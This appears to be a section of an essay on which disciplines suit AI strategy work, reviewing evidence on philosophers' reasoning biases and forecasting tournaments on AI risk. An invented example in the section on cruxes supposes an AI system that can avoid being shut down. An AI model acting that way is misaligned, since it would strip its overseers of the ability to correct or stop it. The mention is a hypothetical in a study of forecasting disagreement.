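The middle row compares eight students with nine, so the decline may be due to chance. The large gain in the social branches fits the explanation Lehman and colleagues favour, which is that those students constantly apply statistical ideas to ordinary human behaviour, while chemists in their first two years mostly study causes that always produce the same effect. Medical students learn that a test can be wrong and that smokers also tend to drink more coffee. Law students practise reasoning about permissions and obligations, which helps with problems like the airport forms.

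The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society* describes a similar pattern in how people explain why a woman who had an excellent meal at a restaurant was disappointed when she returned. First-year college students almost always look for a cause, such as a change of chef. Those who have taken a statistics course often suggest that she was lucky the first time, and graduate students in psychology usually give a statistical answer. Similarly, a donor who funds an institute because of one brilliant paper should expect the next to be less brilliant, because luck probably contributed to the first.

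These results support choosing people for particular skills over looking for the subject that most improves reasoning in general. They may exaggerate the value of psychology, though, because two of the three researchers were psychologists and the questions tested rules that psychologists teach. Chemists might have asked whether a proposed factory could get enough raw materials and energy, which strategists also need to know when studying how fast AI could expand manufacturing. The psychology students may also have learned which mistakes are common in studies of people, rather than a general rule that would help them with computer hardware or arms control.

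Lehman and colleagues did not test philosophers, but they cite research in which an entire logic course failed to improve students' answers to conditional problems, while brief instruction in how obligations work did improve them. This suggests that philosophy students' high LSAT scores may come more from years of reading and criticising arguments in ordinary language than from the formal logic they often study.

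### Philosophers' judgements about moral cases

Strategy researchers often defend a moral view by judging particular cases, as Moorhouse and MacAskill did when they rejected a limit on value because its implications seemed absurd. Such arguments are less reliable than they look if philosophers' judgements depend on irrelevant details. Experiments in the 2000s found that ordinary people's judgements do. As Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* explains, some philosophers replied that trained experts would do better, an argument known as the expertise defence.

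Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order in which people see pairs of moral cases affects philosophers' judgments less than other people's. In one case, Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless you divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, Push, you can save the five only by pushing someone into the boxcar's path. The order affected philosophers' judgments about as much as those of other academics and people outside universities. It also seemed to affect philosophers' principles. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Among philosophers, 62% of those who saw Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first.

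Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), then tested whether philosophers do better when encouraged to reflect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to think about how they would answer if someone described the case differently, and made them wait 15 seconds before responding. These participants took about twice as long as the others.

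The order of the scenarios still mattered. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated diverting the boxcar 3.2 if they saw Switch first and 4.2 if they saw it second, a shift from the good side of the scale to the bad side. When Switch came first, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. The effect was about the same for philosophers as for other participants, and extra thinking time did not reduce it.

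Specialising in ethics did not protect philosophers from order effects either. Some participants saw a case called Drop, in which a lever drops a person into the boxcar's path, instead of Push. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated Switch and their other case equally when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. Among the remaining philosophers, the shift was smaller, from 42% to 52%. The experiment included only about a hundred specialists, so the difference between the groups may be due to chance. There is no sign that ethicists are less susceptible to order effects than other philosophers, and a larger sample would be needed to show whether they are more susceptible.

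The same participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other offers a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. On average, each saves 200. When told how many people would die, 79% of the philosophers and 83% of the other academics chose the gamble. When told how many would be saved, 32% and 43% did. The wording therefore changed the share choosing the gamble by 47 percentage points among philosophers and 40 among other academics.

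These reactions might be less irrational than they look if participants took 200 people "will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the safe option more attractive. But the wording should then have made just as much difference the second time they met such a choice, and their answers instead moved closer to an even split. AI strategists should probably worry about both effects. For example, a reader may be more willing to accept a risky policy when Carlsmith's estimate is presented as a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe than as a 5% risk of it.

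The effect on principles was less consistent. In the 2015 experiment, 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second, so the experiment did not replicate the large difference found in 2012. Presentation clearly affects philosophers' judgements about single cases, but it is uncertain how often it changes the theories they defend.

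Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann found slightly more support for the expertise defence when they compared expert ethicists with laypeople on five well-known biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, but in some cases the ethicists had a slight advantage. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) found that extraversion influenced people's judgements about free will, and that a high score on a test of expert knowledge about free will did not remove the influence.

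One study tested something closer to conceptual analysis, the ability to ignore a word's usual implications when they don't apply. If Ann "sees" a problem, for example, the problem need not be in front of her eyes. According to Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases*, professional philosophers were better at this than psychology undergraduates. But they were just as prone to a related bias, in which a word's most prominent meaning continues to influence how people understand a sentence that uses it differently. The skill would be useful to someone who writes about machine "intelligence" or "desires", words first used for humans and animals. The comparison does not show that philosophy taught it, though, since the two groups differ in many other ways.

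Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have studied how ethicists behave. *(Philosophical) Disagreements are not Rational*, a forum post, mentions research on whether philosophers vote, return library books and show common courtesy, which often found them no better than other people. In one of Schwitzgebel and Rust's surveys, 60% of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy, but the ethicists were not clearly less likely to have eaten meat at their last evening meal. These findings bear only indirectly on research, but they should discourage an AI company from assuming that a moral philosopher will be braver than an engineer when ethics conflicts with profit.

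### Expertise in argument

Philosophers can reply that these experiments test the wrong ability. On this view, their expertise lies in building and criticising arguments over months with colleagues who disagree. A first reaction to a boxcar scenario is only the starting point for that work, and waiting 15 seconds before answering does not reproduce it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves cite a 1991 study in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than other groups, including schoolteachers.

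The reply works well for most research in AI strategy. For example, Carlsmith's distinction between a system that would never seek power and one that will not do so in practice does not depend on anyone's first reaction. The reply is weaker when an argument ends in a judgement that something is absurd, because every reader of a paper meets the cases in the same order and colleagues may share the author's bias. Researchers could give different readers different versions of the same argument and compare their verdicts, which requires a psychologist's skills as much as a philosopher's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest changing how people present choices, or training people with feedback. Forecasters have tried such training.

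### Transfer between subjects

A philosopher who reasons well about ethics will be useful in AI strategy only if the skill transfers to other kinds of problems. Psychologists have doubted that skills transfer this way for more than a century. In the early 1900s, Edward Thorndike found that people who practised estimating the areas of rectangles of one size and shape improved little with rectangles of other sizes and shapes. Later experiments found that people who had solved a puzzle were often no better at a second puzzle with the same logical structure.

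Lehman and colleagues think these experiments led psychologists to give up on transfer too early, because the experiments tested artificial rules after short practice. They think people can transfer rules they already partly understand from daily life, such as the rule that a large sample is more reliable than a small one. In experiments they cite, people who learned this rule with examples from one area used it just as well in others. Students who use a rule for years on varied problems should do better still.

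In a well-known 2002 review, Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued that researchers disagreed about transfer partly because they meant different things by it. They distinguished several kinds of distance between learning and use, including differences in subject, place, time, purpose and social setting. A philosophy seminar is close to AI strategy in some of these ways, since both involve written arguments and critical colleagues. But the subject is different, years may have passed, and the purpose has changed from understanding a question to advising someone who has to act. The distance is probably shorter for a philosopher at Forethought than for one who drafts treaty rules for chip inspections.

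The 2024 review by Prinzing and Vazquez finds that skills often fail to transfer, but suggests that philosophy may be more transferable because philosophers learn a way of questioning that they can apply to almost any topic, as in the philosophy of physics or the philosophy of food. This is plausible, though defenders of many subjects could say something similar, since a historian could apply historical method to chemistry or cooking.

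Argument mapping, in which students diagram how the claims in an argument support one another, may be the best candidate for a philosophical skill that instructors can teach directly. In one study that the review describes, students who learned it for a semester improved more on logic puzzles than students who had wanted to take the course but could not enrol. Independent judges also gave their final essays higher marks for clarity, structure and understanding. In another study, argument mapping seemed to help weak students, while strong ones declined. Students usually learn the method in groups, so some of the benefit may come from the discussion. A strategy organisation could still teach it to an economist in a few months, which would be quicker than finding a philosopher who knows economics.

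### Questions without an answer key

Of the tasks in these studies, those essays come closest to a strategy researcher's work, but the students were mainly explaining other people's arguments. In nearly all the other tests, someone else chose the question, worded it clearly and decided which answers to accept.

Lehman and colleagues counted an answer as correct if experts would agree on it. They also dropped a question that students with high overall scores tended to get wrong. Both are sensible ways to make a test reliable, but they exclude the problems Flynn wanted people to disentangle. Experts do not agree on how to divide the resources of space, or even on what would count as an answer, so a question about it could not appear on the GRE.

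The Air Force's question about overseas bases would have made a good exam problem. A student who correctly compared the bases on cost would have deserved full marks, even without asking how many bombers would survive an attack.

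## Forecasting tournaments that compare generalists with specialists

Forecasting tournaments also give people ready-made questions, but the organisers score the answers against what later happens, so experts don't have to agree in advance on what a good answer looks like. Several tournaments have compared specialists with generalists, and some of their questions were about AI.

### The Brier score

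The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no question it is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Organisers average this over all the questions, and a lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that two governments will sign an agreement on AI this year. If they sign, she scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If they don't, she scores 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

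Forecasters do best on this measure by reporting what they believe. If the true probability of an event is *q*, a forecaster who says *p* scores *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)² on average. The first term is uncertainty that no skill can remove, and the second is the forecaster's error. When *q* is 80%, an answer of 80% scores 0.16 on average, while answers of 60% and 100% both score 0.20. Unpredictable questions raise everyone's score, so a comparison is fair only between people who answered the same questions.

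The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best AI model in its sample. The institute's chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who began studying expert forecasts in the 1980s.

### Political experts and trained volunteers

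Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment (2005) reported on 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and who had made 82,361 forecasts by 2003. Many questions had three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. On average the experts did worse than if they had given each outcome a one-in-three chance. They were hardly more accurate about their own specialism than about subjects on which they were merely well read. Some knowledge did help, since students who worked from short briefings did worse than the experts.

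How people thought mattered more. Tetlock divided forecasters into hedgehogs and foxes, names he took from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most events with one big idea, while foxes draw on many ideas and qualify their conclusions. Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts within their own specialism, perhaps because they knew enough to find good reasons for what they already believed. Tetlock measured these styles with a questionnaire, so his results don't show that a hedgehog would improve by imitating a fox. The styles also don't match academic subjects. A philosopher who applies one moral theory to everything is a hedgehog, and so is an economist who applies one model to everything.

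Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers tested training in the Good Judgment Project, their entry in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. They randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not. The training took less than an hour and taught people, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. In each of the four years, the trained group's Brier scores were 6% to 11% better. A 10% improvement turns a score of 0.20 into 0.18, which is a small gain but takes less than an hour of training. Random assignment also rules out the selection effect that complicates the study of philosophy majors. But most of the questions had answers within about a year, so the skill may not transfer to forecasts about AI several decades ahead.

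The project called the most accurate 2% of its forecasters each year superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters could tell what would and would not happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Few superforecasters were professional political analysts. But they had been the most accurate of thousands of volunteers, whereas researchers usually choose specialists based on their publications and jobs. Comparing the two groups therefore reveals little about generalists who have not shown a talent for forecasting.

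### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters together with specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. There were 169 participants, but the institute has given conflicting accounts of which group had 80 members and which had 89. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the estimates in the first two rows below, and the AI figures come from a later post by the institute.

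| Event by 2100 | Median specialist | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction through AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views, although the groups had four months to debate and the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments. Karger and colleagues find this easier to explain if participants looked for support for what they already thought, knowing they could not be proved wrong for decades, than if everyone weighed the evidence impartially. The people most worried about AI gave extreme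 forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

The format may also be to blame. Participants who commented on the announcement remembered hasty notes, replies that took more than a week, and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One wanted to set up calls to discuss assumptions properly. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

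The two groups probably also differed in more than what they knew. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so many of the experts had links to a community already worried about these risks. People who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. A general tendency to expect disaster could explain this pattern, whereas knowledge of machine learning cannot explain higher estimates for nuclear war.

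The wording of a question can also change the estimates. In a survey of the public, people who gave the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in X") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because the experts had mostly formed their views already and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A commenter replied that even a much smaller effect could still cause very large errors.

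### Checking the near-term forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares specialists with superforecasters on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Overall, specialists answering questions in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. The accuracy of the best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could explain. On AI questions, though, the specialists were clearly more accurate. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

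| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The specialists' Brier score on the Olympiad result, treated as a yes-or-no question, was about 0.84 and the superforecasters' was about 0.95, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have received for answering 50%. AI 2027, by contrast, mostly overestimated progress. Language models improved faster than most people had expected, and this caused all four results in the table, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence for the specialists than to four.

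Specialists were too optimistic about climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the total was 0.01 million. Specialists expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their advantage on AI may therefore come partly from a general tendency to expect technology to advance, which happened to suit AI in those years, and partly from better knowledge.

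Generalists still needed to be good forecasters. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at roughly the third percentile. But individual participants in both expert groups failed to beat a simple program that extended current trends, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the two expert groups. An institute that wants accurate forecasts would probably gain more from asking ten people and taking the median than from finding one person with the ideal background.

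The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views of the long-run risks, so the check did not help identify whose forecasts of extinction to trust. Skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may be a poor guide to judgement about superintelligent machines, so the result doesn't show that such judgement is impossible. More results are due in 2030.

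### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The institute has since set up a larger study, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed forecasts from 339 experts. About half of the total variation in their forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

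The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the predictions of the four kinds of expert it compared. Disagreements about AI may be sharp, but they are likely to be about as large between two economists as between an economist and a computer scientist. This is unusually direct evidence about how professional background relates to predictions, although it doesn't show whose predictions are right. The comparison did not include philosophers.

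In late 2025 the panel predicted how well AI would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

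A commenter on that post cautioned that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. Earlier models had solved three between them, but none had solved more than one. A model with a true success rate from about 15% to 58% could plausibly solve five out of 15. However, the experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. They had expected the best score to rise by about one problem within a year, and it rose by four within weeks.

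In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a member of the panel, compares many such forecasts with what happened. In his assessment, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. He had forecast a best score of 23% on the coding test for the end of 2026, but it had reached 53% by the end of 2025. He blames two mistakes. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't realize that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A numerate person from any discipline could learn to avoid the second mistake.

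Deep technical training did not prevent large errors. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers with papers at top AI conferences. Their median prediction was that AI would solve an important unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though mathematicians have yet to validate the solution fully. Todd says AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

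People who follow AI closely can forecast its progress well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 volunteers, 73% of whom reported some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. They were also nearly right about a test of machine-learning research, but underestimated a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. The volunteers and the panel answered different questions, so we can't tell which group forecasts better. The volunteers' results suggest that close attention to recent data can make up for a lack of seniority.

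Superforecasters have revised their views of AI further than experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers 264 people who twice rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected some milestones slightly earlier than experts did. For example, they predicted that AI would reliably complete eight-hour software tasks in 2028, while experts predicted 2030. If a willingness to change their minds helped superforecasters catch up, that trait could partly replace knowledge of the field, but they caught up only after several years of making less accurate forecasts than the experts.

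### Why informed people still disagree

Specialists might be more worried about AI because they know something the superforecasters don't. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this by bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk from AI and giving them time to study each other's arguments. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes the exercise. The worried group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Participants then looked for cruxes, which the institute defined as questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs about the risk as much as possible.

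Even a good crux may not bring people together, as an invented example shows. Suppose an experiment before 2030 might show that an AI system can avoid being shut down. A worried participant gives this an even chance, and would raise their risk estimate from 20% to 26% if it happened and lower it to 14% if it did not. (The two possible estimates must average to the present one, or the participant should change it now.) A sceptic gives the result a one-in-ten chance and would move from 0.12% to 0.6% if it happened. In that case, the ratio between their estimates falls from 167 to 43, but the gap grows from about 20 percentage points to about 25, and they still disagree about what governments should do.

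Even the outcome might do little to resolve the disagreement. The sceptics gave humanity a 99.88% chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe, and the worried group gave it 80%. If humanity does so, that result would favour the sceptics' view by a factor of only about 1.25.

The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that differences in access to information could not explain the dispute, because if they did, weeks of new material and opposing arguments would have changed people's minds more. The institute's researchers attributed much of the dispute to worldview, meaning assumptions about how the world usually works. Some people reason from the history of technology, in which societies have adapted to each new invention, and want strong evidence before they expect anything different. Those who start from the idea of a new kind of agent more capable than humans want strong evidence that people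 would stay in control.

Other results fit this explanation. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-term indicators. In Epoch AI's survey, those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as those who expected this later. The disagreement is also partly about timing. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), some people who are sceptical about the risk this century see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years.

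If worldviews cause much of the disagreement, teaching the sceptics more machine learning will probably not end it. Philosophers might help people state their starting assumptions and notice when they are arguing about the burden of proof. But the researchers had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, and their failure to agree in a few weeks is weak evidence about what longer study could achieve. Specialist knowledge may also shape a worldview over many years, which would make the two hard to separate.

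### What a tournament cannot score

Before a tournament can begin, someone has to turn a vague topic into a question with a definite answer. To forecast whether artificial general intelligence would exist by 2030, the 2022 organisers asked whether Nick Bostrom would say that it did. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%. The later panel used a definition instead: a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel predicted when most of its own members would agree that such a system existed. Choosing between these ways of framing the question is conceptual work that forecasters are not scored on.

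Strategists also need to know what would happen if someone adopted a policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes such conditional questions from ordinary ones. Suppose forecasters estimate how many serious AI accidents there will be if a country passes a reporting law and if it doesn't. They can check only one of the two estimates, because the country will either pass the law or not. Even a correct estimate may mislead, because countries might pass the law after a run of accidents, which would make reporting laws look dangerous. Working out whether the law affected the number of accidents requires the training in research methods that Lehman and colleagues found in psychology students.

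AI systems can now do much of the work that tournaments score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically level with superforecasters in July 2026, though the institute had last collected human forecasts for that test in 2024. In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a competition open to people and programs. But Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters finished slightly ahead of the ten best programs, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. The forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, suggests that using forecasts well may be harder than producing them.

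If accurate answers to precise questions become easy to get, strategy organisations will have less reason to hire people mainly for their Brier scores. But somebody has to recognise that secret loyalties might matter before a program can estimate the chance that a company will publish an audit for them by a given date. The 2023 search for cruxes came closer to testing the ability to recognise important questions, because participants had to find questions and could compare them by how much the answers would change their minds. That measure depends on people's guesses about how they would react, and it misses questions whose importance nobody in the group has yet understood.
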